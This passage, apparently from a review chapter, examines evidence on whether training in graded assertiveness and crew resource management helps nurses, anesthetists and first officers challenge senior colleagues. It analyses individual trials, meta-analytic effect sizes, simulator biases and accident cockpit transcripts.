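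In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put anesthesia residents (doctors training in the specialty) through simulated cases before and after a debriefing that taught the rule together with advocacy-inquiry. After the debriefing, the residents challenged senior physicians more often and worded their challenges better. Because the residents were compared only with their own earlier performance, the improvement may have come partly from the rule and partly from having just been through a similar case and discussed it.

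*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) used a stronger design and found no effect. The participants were 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions, attending a mandatory crisis management course between 2008 and 2011. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation. The other 36 had a lesson in cardiopulmonary resuscitation before the operation and the workshop afterward. According to the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop covered the reasons for speaking up, conversational techniques, a rubric and role-play.

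During the operation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse turned on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment after air entered the patient's veins. The researchers analyzed videos of the case and found no statistically significant difference between the groups in challenges to any of the three events. With groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting a rise in challenges from 50 to 80 percent but would usually have missed a rise from 50 to 65 percent. The training therefore probably did not have a large benefit, but it may have had a modest one.

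The missing comparison group in the residents' study is enough to account for the conflict between these two results. If residents do better in a later case regardless of what they hear in between, the two-challenge rule may have contributed little. But there are other possible explanations:

- The residents learned the rule after a case in which they had been able to see their own failures. The anesthesiologists had their workshop before they met any of the three events, and their debriefing came after the researchers had taken the measurement. If feedback is as important as it was for Smith-Jentsch's students, this order put the workshop at a disadvantage.
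- A resident is junior to the physician in charge. A practicing anesthesiologist does not stand in the same relation to a surgeon, a nurse or a colleague, so a script that helps juniors overcome the authority gradient had less to offer.
- Practicing specialists have had years to settle into habits, and 50 minutes is a short time in which to change them.

The anesthesiologists' comments in the debriefings support a further explanation, that many of their difficulties had nothing to do with wording. The hurdles they mentioned most often were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. Familiarity was also among the five things they most often said helped, so knowing a colleague well can evidently make speaking up easier or harder. Another of the five was having a rubric, the sort of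 tool that the workshop supplied, although supplying it made no detectable difference to what they did.

Da Silva and colleagues found a much larger effect when they tested nursing students with the injection scenario. They randomly assigned 92 third-year students at a Canadian university to one of two kinds of preparation, e-mailed three weeks before the test. One group received a paper case and slides on the two-challenge rule. The other received an interactive video of a student nurse dealing with a conflict, with multiple-choice questions and decision points where they could practice the rule repeatedly. Two assessors who did not know each student's group watched the exercise, which 83 students completed. In the video group, 36 of 44 students (82 percent) used the rule correctly, compared with 15 of 39 (39 percent) in the paper group.

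The difference is 43 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Dropouts cannot explain it. Seven students left the paper group and two left the video group. Even if all seven would have used the rule and neither of the two would have, the rates would still be 78 percent in the video group and 48 percent in the paper group. An effect this large would almost certainly have shown up in Raemer's trial.

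However, Da Silva's assessors counted the rule as used correctly if a student used advocacy-inquiry, which is an unusual definition of success. A student who said "That's the wrong site" and then "Stop, it's the wrong site" would have challenged clearly twice but might have failed for not asking a question. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore be in how the students phrased their objections. A designer who wants juniors to stop errors should score and report separately whether the junior made a challenge, how many times they repeated it, and whether they used the taught form.

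In a Swiss experiment described in *U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022), two-person anesthesia teams prepared a mannequin for surgery twice while a confederate doctor broke minor hygiene rules, violations that a colleague might easily overlook. Between the runs, 12 teams received information about hygiene. Another eight received the same information and did a short exercise in which they reflected on why they hold back and learned a simple way to word a concern. Nobody spoke up in the first run. In the second, the teams that did the exercise spoke up 13 percent more than the others.

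The comparison is well designed. Both groups did the task twice and learned which acts broke the rules, so reminders about hygiene cannot explain the difference. But 20 teams is a very small sample, and the summary does not report how many violations drew a response. Because the baseline was zero, "13 percent more" probably means 13 percentage points, which would leave most violations unchallenged unless the comparison group also improved a great deal. The researchers had already presented the work in a poster at a simulation meeting, *U can't touch this* (2017).

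Participants in the same experiment rated their ability to speak up at an average of 5.5 out of 7 from the start, and the exercise did not change this. Yet people who were quite sure they would speak up had just watched a doctor break hygiene rules and kept quiet. Anyone using a confidence questionnaire to evaluate the course would have wrongly concluded beforehand that it was unnecessary and afterward that it had no effect.

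Who benefits from training varies from one study to the next. Weiss (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety*, evaluated a course for nurses and residents in anesthesia teams. The course improved the nurses' behavior in simulation but had no effect on the residents, although residents had improved in Pian-Smith's study. In separate work on two-person anesthesia teams, Weiss found that people who saw themselves as assertive, independent and persistent spoke up more, and those who saw themselves as kind and helpful spoke up less, so temperament seems to have some influence alongside status.

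These scenarios provide little evidence about the last step of a script. Da Silva's exercise rewarded students at the second challenge, and a minor lapse in hand hygiene is no reason to take over from a doctor. An airline could not infer from either experiment that trained first officers would use a takeover clause.

### What trainees said they would do

Many evaluations never test how trainees respond to a senior colleague's mistake. In *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) reviewed research published through 2012. They found two studies in which training improved the behavior of interns and residents, and three in which more participants felt able to speak up afterward. More recent trials also divide between those that measure behavior and those that measure whether participants feel able to speak up.

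Omura, Levett-Jones and Stone (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of an assertiveness communication training programme*, studied 123 third-year nursing students at two Japanese institutions. The training was a 90-minute workshop with advance reading, slides, videos, discussion and role-play. The researchers rolled a die to assign whole classes to answer the questionnaires either before or after the workshop. The students read three scenarios and stated whether they would speak up in each. Of those who answered after the workshop, 74 percent said yes to all three, compared with 61 percent of those who answered before it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), nor was the difference of about 0.3 of a standard deviation on a general assertiveness scale.

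The study could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so a smaller effect remains possible. Trained students believed no more strongly than untrained students that doctors, senior nurses and colleagues would approve of their speaking up, and if anything believed it less. They also felt no more in control of whether they could speak up. The workshop may have taught students how to object without changing their expectation that others would react badly, which is what the status explanation would predict.

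In the untrained group, 61 percent of students already intended to speak up every time. Schmutz's anesthesia teams were just as optimistic about speaking up, but they stayed silent. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ in country and profession. Still, when stated intentions start this high, a questionnaire can measure little improvement.

Stutz and colleagues compared simulation with video as ways to teach infection control in the operating room. According to Sriharan, Pillay and colleagues (2026), in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, the 54 people in the simulation group did no better than the 31 in the video group on knowledge or on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished. The simulation group did report more willingness to speak up. The reviewers accept that the allocation was truly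 random but criticize the concealment of the allocation, the lack of blinding and the way the two groups were treated. The lack of blinding matters because the only difference was self-reported, and participants who have sat through an elaborate simulation may feel they ought to report a benefit.

Virtual reality could let trainees practice without actors or a simulation room. In Jeong and Kim's study, 28 fourth-year nursing students at one Korean university spent a 150-minute session on ten virtual scenarios, and 28 at another university discussed three of the scenarios in groups of four. Both groups scored higher afterward on a five-item questionnaire about speaking up, and the difference between them was not significant. The students who discussed the scenarios improved more on three other measures, including confidence in clinical decisions. Because each university received only one kind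 of training, differences between the universities may have affected the comparison.

Jeong and Kim call the questionnaire result an improvement in "speak-up performance," but the students filled in the form at the end of the session, before returning to a ward. A higher score therefore cannot reflect anything they did for patients after the training, and is better evidence of intention. One student admitted that they might have hesitated and stayed silent "if this had been a real situation."

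The virtual scenarios recorded how the 28 students in that group behaved. In one scenario 24 of them (86 percent) kept silent, and in another only two (7 percent) did. At most 57 percent spoke up adequately in any scenario. These figures are rough because a single researcher rated every response as it happened, and the rating determined what the student saw next. Some silent students may also have missed the error. Even so, the rate of silence varied widely across scenarios for the same students after the same lesson, so the results of a test with one planned error may depend more on the error than on the course.

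Every student met the scenarios in order of increasing difficulty, and silence was less common in the hardest (25 to 39 percent) than in the easiest (39 to 82 percent). Jeong and Kim attribute this progress to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but students may have spoken up more because the errors in the later scenarios were more obvious or more alarming. Giving students the scenarios in different orders would have distinguished between these explanations.

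Hur and colleagues followed their participants for longer. They compared 18 new nurses who took the virtual-reality course with 18 who had a 110-minute lecture, video and discussion on the same techniques. Participants joined the lecture group until it was full, and the rest went into the virtual-reality group, so the assignment was not random. Six weeks later, the virtual-reality group had better attitudes toward collaboration between doctors and nurses. The groups did not differ in how clearly the nurses thought they communicated, or in the number of errors and near misses they reported.

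Hur and colleagues conclude that the program enhanced assertive communication skills, but they never observed any communication. They measured clarity by having nurses rate themselves on a version of a form originally made for observers. On this scale, the virtual-reality group improved immediately and then declined, while the lecture group kept its gain. The researchers suggest that the virtual-reality group may have become more self-critical. This is possible, and an observer using the original form could have checked it. The extra 90 minutes of training are another possible reason for the better attitudes.

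Training can change behavior without changing confidence. This happened with Schmutz's teams, and Chen, Wu and Kang (2023) found the same pattern when they pooled studies of nurses in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*. The usual worry is the opposite, that training changes what people say more than what they do. Attitude and confidence are therefore unreliable substitutes for behavior, whether they change or stay the same.

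### How a simulator can flatter a course

Da Silva and colleagues kept the injection error secret, but before the exercise they gave students a broad overview of its learning objectives, the main one being to use the two-challenge rule on the nurse. A student who has heard this will probably watch for an error and treat the nurse's first odd remark as a cue. The overview affected both groups, so it does not explain why the video group did better, but it makes 82 percent a poor forecast of what the same students would do on a ward.

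Expectation can also exaggerate the difference between groups, even in a fair randomized trial. Suppose juniors at work notice half of their seniors' errors, and training raises the share of noticed errors they challenge from 40 to 80 percent. Challenges then rise from 20 to 40 percent of all errors. In a simulator where trainees expect errors and notice 95 percent of them, the same training raises challenges from 38 to 76 percent. The gain is almost twice as large, although the training has the same effect on willingness to speak.

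Another problem is that trainees who have practiced the tested scenario may only be remembering the answer. In a before-and-after study, the first case gives them practice for the second. A comparison group that also does the task twice, like Schmutz's, controls for much of this advantage, but not all of it if only one group has just heard that the researchers want people to speak up. Da Silva's video and paper case both contained a conflict that called for the two-challenge rule, but the video was closer in form to the final exercise and let students repeat the exchange. Some of the video's advantage may come from that resemblance, and might shrink if the senior in the exercise were a surgeon and the error a wrong dose.

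Testing trainees immediately measures what they can do while the phrases are fresh. Schmutz's teams began their second run directly after the lesson, and Jeong and Kim's students answered their questionnaire before leaving. The three weeks in Da Silva's trial were not necessarily a delay, because students could have used the video at any point before the exercise, perhaps the night before. Hur's follow-up was the longest, at six weeks, but it relied on self-report. None of these trials shows whether a first officer could still use the phrases after eleven months, which an airline that retrains its pilots once a year needs to know.

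These biases make Raemer's result more informative. The anesthesiologists faced the test in a simulator, during the same course as the workshop, and the workshop still made no detectable difference. A simulator can also understate the effect of training. An anesthesiologist may take a sleeping surgeon for bad acting and wait to see what happens, or be too busy with a simulated emergency to object to a speakerphone. Still, the best-controlled trial suggests that a short workshop isn't enough for experienced staff.

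A more demanding test would take place weeks or months after the course, during an exercise announced for another purpose. It would use an unfamiliar senior and raters who don't know which participants took the course. Trainees should face several new errors in varying order, because silence varied widely among Jeong and Kim's scenarios. In some episodes, the senior should do something unusual but correct. Otherwise, a trainee who objects to everything would get a perfect score, and captains who have flown with such a trainee may stop listening to them. Afterward, the evaluator should ask trainees whether they suspected a test and report the results separately for those who did.

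In the table, a dash means that there is no result to report for that kind of outcome.

| Study | Training or comparison | Observed challenge or assertive behavior | Intention, attitude or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Jentsch and colleagues | Attitude training against skill training | Changed only with practice and feedback | Attitudes improved with both |
| Pian-Smith and colleagues | The same residents before and after a debriefing | Improved toward senior physicians | — |
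| Raemer and colleagues | Workshop before the test against workshop after it | No significant difference in three events | — |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Interactive video against paper case | 82 against 39 percent used the rule correctly | Confidence higher with video |
| Schmutz and colleagues | Hygiene and speaking-up lesson against hygiene lesson | 13 percent more speaking up | Confidence unchanged |
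| Weiss | Course for nurses and residents | Improved among nurses only | — |
| Jeong and Kim | Virtual reality against discussion | Recorded for the virtual-reality group only, with 7 to 86 percent silent | Self-reported speaking up rose in both groups, with no significant difference |
| Hur and colleagues | Virtual reality against lecture and discussion | — | Better attitudes with virtual reality at six weeks, no difference in self-rated clarity |
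| Omura and colleagues | Students surveyed after a workshop against students surveyed before it | — | 74 against 61 percent intended to speak up every time, not significant |
| Stutz and colleagues, as reported by Sriharan and colleagues | Simulation against video | — | More willingness to speak up with simulation |

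## Reading the pooled results

Trials of assertiveness training disagree, so someone choosing a course is likely to turn to reviews. A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet stated criteria, and a meta-analysis also averages their results. A common summary of these reviews is that training improves attitudes more reliably than behavior, and behavior more reliably than outcomes such as harm to patients.

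"More reliably" could mean that researchers have measured attitudes more often than behavior, that training changes attitudes more, or that attitudes improve in a greater share of studies. Any of these can be true without the others. If 20 researchers hand out questionnaires and two watch trainees in a simulator, there will be more evidence about attitudes even if the training changes behavior far more.

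### How often researchers measure each level

Researchers who train nurses to speak up have mostly measured learning. *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (Lee, De Gagne and colleagues, 2022) sorted 21 studies published between 1981 and 2020 by Kirkpatrick's four levels. All 21 measured learning, which includes attitudes and confidence. Five measured reactions, two measured behavior, and one measured results, the fourth level, for the nurses, but none measured what happened to patients.

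Only two studies measured outcomes at the behavior level, which is too few to show whether training reliably changes behavior. Lee, De Gagne and colleagues still conclude that training can improve nurses' "assertiveness or speak-up behaviors," but much of the support for this presumably comes from nurses' self-reports.

*Assertiveness educational interventions for nursing students and nurses* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023, led by a different Lee) covers 14 experimental studies published between 2012 and 2022, mostly from Asian countries. Most of the studies measured speaking up by self-report, so "speaking-up behavior" in the title or abstract of a nursing study may refer to a questionnaire score. The reviewers ask researchers to observe what participants do in simulations or on the ward instead of surveying their intentions.

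The word "assertiveness" causes a similar problem. *Assertiveness in Nursing* (2025) reports that training studies found gains in nurses' self-confidence, self-esteem, psychological well-being and engagement with their work. These gains are worthwhile, but a nurse could make all of them without ever contradicting a surgeon.

Emergency departments show the opposite pattern. In *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies of training in skills such as communication, leadership and situational awareness. Their summary of findings draws on all 15 studies for behavior, nine for learning and none for reactions. One reason is that they included only studies that reported on team performance, patient safety or clinical processes, which ruled out studies that measured only attitudes. How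 often each level appears in a review therefore depends partly on the inclusion criteria.

### What a standardized mean difference of 0.58 means

Chen and colleagues give the pooled estimate most relevant to graded assertiveness. They searched for studies published up to December 2022 in which nurses or nursing students learned to speak up about medical errors. Their review includes 11 studies with 1,299 participants, and their meta-analysis uses nine of these, with 804 participants. Trained participants scored higher on speaking-up behavior than control groups, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.58 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.03.

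An SMD puts results from different scales into a common unit. For each study, the analyst subtracts the untrained group's average from the trained group's average and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

SMD = (trained average − untrained average) / standard deviation

Suppose observers score nurses on a 20-point checklist and the standard deviation is 5 points. An SMD of 0.58 then means trained nurses score about three points higher on average. By a widely used convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

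If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the SMD also shows how much the groups overlap. The average trained nurse scores 0.58 standard deviations above the average untrained nurse, which is higher than about 72 percent of untrained nurses. If training had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The ends of the confidence interval give 56 percent and 85 percent, so the data are consistent with anything from a barely noticeable benefit to a large one.

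If an evaluator picked one trained and one untrained nurse at random, the trained nurse would have the higher score about 66 percent of the time. The 72 percent figure does not mean that 72 percent of trained nurses speak up, or that training helped 72 percent of them.

The confidence interval is also wide for a meta-analysis of this size. If the true benefit were the same in all nine studies and their results differed only through sampling error, 804 participants would give an interval of about 0.44 to 0.72. The actual interval is three times as wide. Some of the studies may not have contributed to this estimate, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Sampling error alone would produce an interval this wide only if the estimate were based on about 80 participants, fewer than the average study had. The benefit probably varied a good deal from one course to another.

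The interval of 0.14 to 1.03 describes the average effect of many courses, but a hospital will buy only one, and that course could fail even if the average effect is clearly positive. As a rough estimate, if all nine studies contributed equally, the width of the interval implies that nearly one course in five has no benefit or does harm. The proportion would be lower if fewer studies contributed.

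The 0.58 may also partly reflect nurses' own accounts of their behavior. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that most researchers relied on self-report, and Chen and colleagues drew on much the same literature. A buyer who wants evidence about challenges would need to check who did the scoring in each pooled study and whether they saw the nurse act.

### From 38 to 78 percent

In the same meta-analysis, nurses spoke up about medical errors 38 percent of the time before training and 78 percent afterward. These percentages sound more impressive than an SMD and are easier to understand, but they are weaker evidence because they compare nurses with themselves, without a control group.

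As with Pian-Smith's residents, some of the nurses' improvement may come from having taken the test before. Subtracting a control group's improvement would remove much of this effect. If untrained nurses would have risen from 38 to 58 percent just by repeating the test, training accounts for half of the 40-point gain.

The SMD of 0.58 gives a rough idea of how much might be left after such a subtraction. Suppose that nurses' inclination to speak up is normally distributed, and that a nurse speaks once this inclination passes some threshold. If 38 percent pass the threshold before training, moving everyone up by 0.58 standard deviations brings the figure to about 61 percent, a gain of 23 points instead of 40. The ends of the confidence interval give final rates of 43 and 77 percent, so even the higher rate is slightly below 78 percent.

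This conversion is approximate because the SMD and the percentages may come from different studies. The starting rate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 14 to 68 percent, compared with 70 to 85 percent for the later rate. A true starting rate of 60 percent would fit the data and reduce the gain to 18 points. One would expect such a wide range before training if some studies used obvious errors and others used subtle ones. Jeong and Kim used both kinds within a single course.

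### Whether attitudes and confidence changed too

Two accounts of the same meta-analysis seem to disagree about attitudes and confidence. Chen and colleagues report that both differed markedly before and after training. According to AHRQ's summary of their review, training significantly improved the nurses' behavior, "but not their attitude or confidence." Depending on which account they rely on, readers will conclude either that training improved everything or that nurses learned to act without becoming more confident.

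The accounts are compatible if they refer to different comparisons. Trained nurses can become much more confident between the first and second tests yet end up no more confident than a control group, if the control group also improves. This happened with self-reported speaking up in Jeong and Kim's study. The one comparison with control groups that Chen and colleagues emphasize, an SMD of 0.58, is for behavior. The most likely reading is therefore that attitudes and confidence rose after training, but the pooled studies did not show a larger rise than in the control groups.

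Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. If few controlled studies measured confidence, the pooled analysis could have missed a moderate benefit. The meta-analysis therefore only weakly supports the idea that behavior can improve while confidence stays the same. Schmutz's experiment, which had a separate comparison group, is a clearer example. Neither supports the claim that training improves attitudes more than behavior.

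### Larger effects from broader courses

The largest pooled effects come from studies of crew resource management (CRM) training. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations. Participants rated the training 4 out of 5 on average. The effects on attitudes and behavior were both large, so these results don't show a larger effect on attitudes than on behavior. The effect on knowledge was medium. Kirkpatrick's framework counts both knowledge and attitudes as "learning", so a summary that says only that training improves learning would hide the difference between them.

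In acute hospital care, behavior came out well ahead of attitudes. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, pooled 20 studies published between 1985 and 2013 and found these effects, in the same unit as the SMD:

| Measure | Pooled effect | Share of untrained people below the average trained person, if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|
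| Knowledge | 1.05 | 85 percent |
| Attitudes | 0.22 | 59 percent |
| Behavior | 1.25 | 89 percent |

Participants rated the courses at 4.25 out of 5, so they liked the training much more than it changed their attitudes.

Training may appear to change attitudes less than behavior partly because attitude scores have little room to rise. If trainees already average 4.5 out of 5 on a teamwork questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average can rise by at most one standard deviation, which is less than the pooled effect on behavior. The high stated intentions of Omura's untrained students suggest that this is a realistic concern.

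The comparison may also favor behavior measures because instructors often teach the same acts that raters later look for on a checklist, and the test often takes place in a simulator soon after the lesson. An attitude questionnaire covers broader beliefs that a one-day course is less likely to change. The comparison of 1.25 with 0.22 is therefore partly between a test that closely matches the lesson and one that doesn't. O'Dea and colleagues also call for more precise outcome measures and stronger research designs, which is a reason to treat the 1.25 with caution.

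The large figures do not apply to graded assertiveness alone, because it is only one part of CRM. Suppose a behavior checklist has ten equally weighted items, and only one concerns challenging a senior. A course could raise the other nine by the same amount, leave the junior as silent as before, and still produce nine-tenths of the gain from raising all ten. A course that improved only the challenge item would produce one-tenth of that gain and might look like a failure.

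The pooled emergency department results also don't separate challenges from other kinds of communication. Zhang and colleagues found that communication improved in eight studies, but they group assertive communication with information sharing and closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats a message back so the speaker can check it. A nurse could improve at closed-loop communication by accurately repeating a doctor's wrong dose without challenging it.

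Chen's estimate of 0.58 is much smaller than O'Dea's 1.25, but it concerns training aimed at speaking up. That makes it a better starting point for someone designing a graded assertiveness course, even though the nurses' courses varied in content and did not all teach fixed steps. None of these meta-analyses isolates the effect of a graded script, so they cannot show whether PACE works better than CUS, or whether either works better than simply telling people to speak up.

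### Why reviewers keep finding mixed results

*Does crew resource management training work?* found generally positive reactions to training but mixed results for learning and behavior. Liking a course is different from changing one's attitude toward a captain, and someone who confuses the two could easily arrive at the common summary that attitudes improve more reliably than behavior.

The label "mixed" may also be less informative than it seems. Reviewers often use it when only some studies found a statistically significant benefit, but small studies often miss real benefits. If a course has a true effect of 0.58 and each study has 20 people per group, only about four studies in ten will find a significant difference. A reviewer of ten such studies would call the results mixed even though the course worked equally well in all of them. A meta-analysis avoids this mistake because it uses the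 size of every difference, significant or not.

If the true effects in every study equaled O'Dea's averages, 1.25 for behavior and 0.22 for attitudes, researchers with 20 people per group would find a significant change in behavior about 97 percent of the time and in attitudes about 10 percent of the time. But reviewers found mixed results for behavior too, so its true effect must be smaller than 1.25 in many settings.

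The best support for the common summary comes from a review that did not pool study results. In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) examined 14 interventions meant to make healthcare staff feel safer speaking up or speak up more. For questioning, challenging, reporting or speaking up, they list five studies as showing improvement, three as showing mixed results and one as showing no significant effect. One study is counted as both improved and mixed.

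The picture is less favorable if one considers how each researcher measured the result. Four of the five "improved" studies relied on surveys, self-reports or counts of reported concerns. In the fifth, medical teams took part in a simulated resuscitation, and the trained group asked more questions, shared more information and asserted themselves more often than the control group. Researchers also watched how people spoke up in simulated exercises in three other studies:

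- Pian-Smith's anesthesia residents improved after training, although O’Donovan and McAuliffe class the overall result as mixed.
- Newly qualified doctors who watched videos of senior physicians describing their own difficulties in speaking up showed no significant improvement in behavior. Their attitudes toward speaking up to seniors did improve.
- Raemer's anesthesiologists showed no significant change.

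By this count, observed behavior clearly improved in one study, improved with some qualification in another and did not improve in two. In the study of new doctors, attitudes changed but behavior didn't, which fits the common summary exactly. But four studies are a weak basis for a general rule, and this count has the same weakness as any other "mixed" result. O'Donovan and McAuliffe doubt that education alone can change deeply rooted habits of speaking up, and they recommend longer programs that also involve leaders and the organization.

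An earlier review by Omura's group, *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students* (2017), was more positive. It included eight papers from the United States, Australia, Ireland and Taiwan, and found that training was effective "to some degree" with every group except experienced anesthesiologists. That exception presumably comes from Raemer's trial of 71 anesthesiologists, which O'Donovan and McAuliffe also include. If so, the two reviews' agreement about experienced staff is not independent confirmation.

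Agreement among weak studies can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for each result with GRADE, a widely used system that accounts for flaws in the studies and how well their findings agree. They judged certainty to be moderate for communication, leadership and overall teamwork, low to moderate for attitudes, and low for confidence. Behavior again rated higher than attitudes, although the ratings measure how far to trust a finding, not how large the effect is.

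Even the moderate rating for behavior may be too high. Twelve of the 15 studies compared participants before and after training without a control group, and few used raters who did not know which recordings were made after the course. Zhang and colleagues raised their ratings where findings were consistent, but if participants in nearly every study improved through practice, the findings would be consistent even if the course had no effect. The two randomized trials in the review deserve more weight than the agreement among the other studies.

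Reviewers have also tried to identify what makes some courses more successful than others. Chen and colleagues point to structured content, several teaching methods and enough training time. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that opportunities to practice helped, and *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students* favors face-to-face teaching with support from leaders. These conclusions come from comparing studies that differed in many ways. A hospital that pays for a longer course may also have keener staff or more supportive managers, and either could explain a better result. The advice about practice has firmer support because Smith-Jentsch and her coauthors tested it in an experiment.

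### Outcomes for patients and organizations

Reviewers agree most that the evidence on outcomes is poor. *Does crew resource management training work?* could not establish an effect on safety, and neither could a 2001 review by some of the same researchers. To make progress, the later review proposed a mandate for the training community, access to data and more resources. Eight years later, O'Dea and colleagues still found insufficient evidence of a benefit to clinical care, or of any long-term effect.

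The 2026 review of emergency departments added only a little to this evidence. One study without a control group found that total resuscitation time fell by about 16 percent after training. That study and one other found that teams left out fewer required steps. Zhang and colleagues rated the certainty of such results as low or very low, and none of the 15 studies reported an effect on deaths or complications.

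Sample size is one obstacle. Suppose that 5 percent of patients suffer preventable harm and that training lowers this to 4 percent, a worthwhile reduction of one-fifth. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and more if patients treated by the same team tend to have similar results. The largest group of patients in any of the emergency department studies was 650, so finding no effect on harm in a study of that size would be almost uninformative.

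Researchers also disagree about whether a rise or a fall in reported problems counts as success. In one study that O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe, near misses and serious incidents requiring a formal investigation fell markedly after operating room staff took a course. In another, reports of unprofessional behavior rose over three years after clinicians learned to confront it, and the reviewers count this as an improvement. Both interpretations are reasonable, but reports can also fall because staff have stopped reporting or rise because colleagues are behaving worse. Evaluators who don't decide in advance what a rise or a fall would mean can treat either result as proof that the course worked.

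### Which version of the summary survives

| Review | Training covered | Attitudes and other learning | Behavior | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does crew resource management training work?* | CRM in several industries | Mixed | Mixed | Effect on safety unknown |
| O'Connor and colleagues | CRM | Large effect on attitudes, medium on knowledge | Large effect | Not pooled |
| O'Dea and colleagues | CRM in acute care | Small effect on attitudes, large on knowledge | Large effect | Insufficient evidence |
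| Chen and colleagues | Speaking up, for nurses | No clear advantage over control groups | Medium effect, wide interval | Not pooled |
| Zhang and colleagues | Non-technical skills in emergency departments | Improved, low to moderate certainty | Improved, mostly moderate certainty | Low or very low certainty |

Training usually improves the behavior that researchers measure, often in a simulator or by self-report, but the size of the improvement varies widely between courses. The effect on patients remains unknown, so the common summary is right about outcomes if "less reliably" means that nobody has good evidence either way. The pooled effects on behavior are at least as large as those on attitudes, so here the summary is right only about how often researchers have measured each, and chiefly for courses that teach nurses to speak up.

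An evaluator can use the pooled estimate to plan a new study, but it may be too high. Small studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published, and O'Connor and colleagues complain that many researchers leave out the figures a meta-analysis needs. A trial needs about 48 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an SMD of 0.58, more than the 35 and 36 in Raemer's trial. If the true effect is 0.3, which is well within Chen's interval, it needs about 175 in each group.

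## Checking behavior in real operations

Most of the pooled gains in behavior come from simulators or from trainees' own reports, so an airline that trains its first officers still has to find out whether they challenge captains on ordinary flights. Pilots may act differently when someone is checking them. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002*, on a 2011 crash in the Arctic, describes how some Boeing 737 pilots at First Air let the GPS turn the aircraft onto its final approach, which management considered unacceptable. Pilots told the investigators that they would not do this in training or on a proficiency check. First officers may likewise challenge captains more readily when they are being checked than on ordinary flights.

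Several kinds of field evidence can help to close this gap, and each has a blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit recordings from accidents | What the crew said, in what order, and how the captain replied | Flights on which a challenge prevented an accident |
| Accident records sorted by who was flying | Patterns across hundreds of events | Whether the other pilot noticed the error or mentioned it |
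| Surveys and interviews | Silence that left no trace, and the reasons for it | Occasions that people forgot or never recognized |
| Trained observers on ordinary flights | Challenges that worked as well as those that failed | What crews do when nobody is watching |
| Routine flight data | Whether a crew broke off a bad approach | Who prompted the decision |

Observers and flight data are especially useful because they cover flights that end safely. At the time of the crash, First Air had not taken part in an observation program and had stopped analyzing its flight data while it changed contractors.

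### What crews said before 172 accidents

The largest study of real cockpit speech covers only accidents. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) uses 172 transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018 that killed 11,001 people. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked every turn in which someone raised a hazard or expressed concern. Crews did so at least once in all but two of the accidents, one of which was the bombing of Air India Flight 182.

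This result is strong evidence against the idea that accidents happen because crews say nothing at all, but much weaker evidence that juniors challenge their captains. The count includes captains' own remarks and hazards unrelated to a captain's decision. Before one military crash, for example, the copilot spoke up about a hazard, saying "lot of birds here", but he was not challenging the captain, who agreed with him.

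Noort and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people voiced about 44 percent of their concerns, but the two figures measure different things. If a crew has eight separate concerns and voices each one 44 percent of the time, it will voice at least one of them 99 percent of the time. Crews could therefore speak up before nearly every accident and still not voice more than half of their concerns.

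Concerns made up 14 percent of the turns in an average transcript, and this share fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year. It was lower after 1981, the year the researchers used to mark the arrival of CRM. They had expected crews to voice more concerns after CRM training began.

They suggest two reasons why this might be good news. When a captain listens the first time, the first officer doesn't have to repeat the concern, so a transcript may contain ten concerns if the captain ignored the first nine but only one if the captain acted immediately. CRM may also have prevented some accidents, which would keep the crews who used it best out of the data.

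A sample of accidents can make it look as if first officers challenge captains less often after training, even when they challenge more often. Suppose that captains make 1,000 dangerous errors and untrained first officers challenge 400 of them. Captains correct 90 percent of the challenged errors and half of the others, and the rest end in accidents. A challenge then precedes 40 of the 340 accidents, or 12 percent. After training, first officers challenge twice as many of the 1,000 errors, 800, and captains correct 99 percent of these and still half of the others. A challenge then precedes only 8 of the 108 accidents, or 7 percent.

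The same figures would also fit less encouraging explanations. Juniors may simply have become quieter. Later transcripts may contain more routine conversation before the emergency, which would lower the share without any change in behavior. Flight engineers also disappeared from most cockpits during these decades, leaving one fewer person who might have raised a concern.

Using 1981 as the dividing year is also a problem because, as Noort and colleagues acknowledge, airlines did not all introduce CRM at once. International rules made it mandatory only in 1995, and Canada required it of airlines from 1996. A comparison of accidents before and after 1981 therefore puts many untrained crews in the trained group. It also cannot separate the effects of CRM from those of other changes in aviation after that year.

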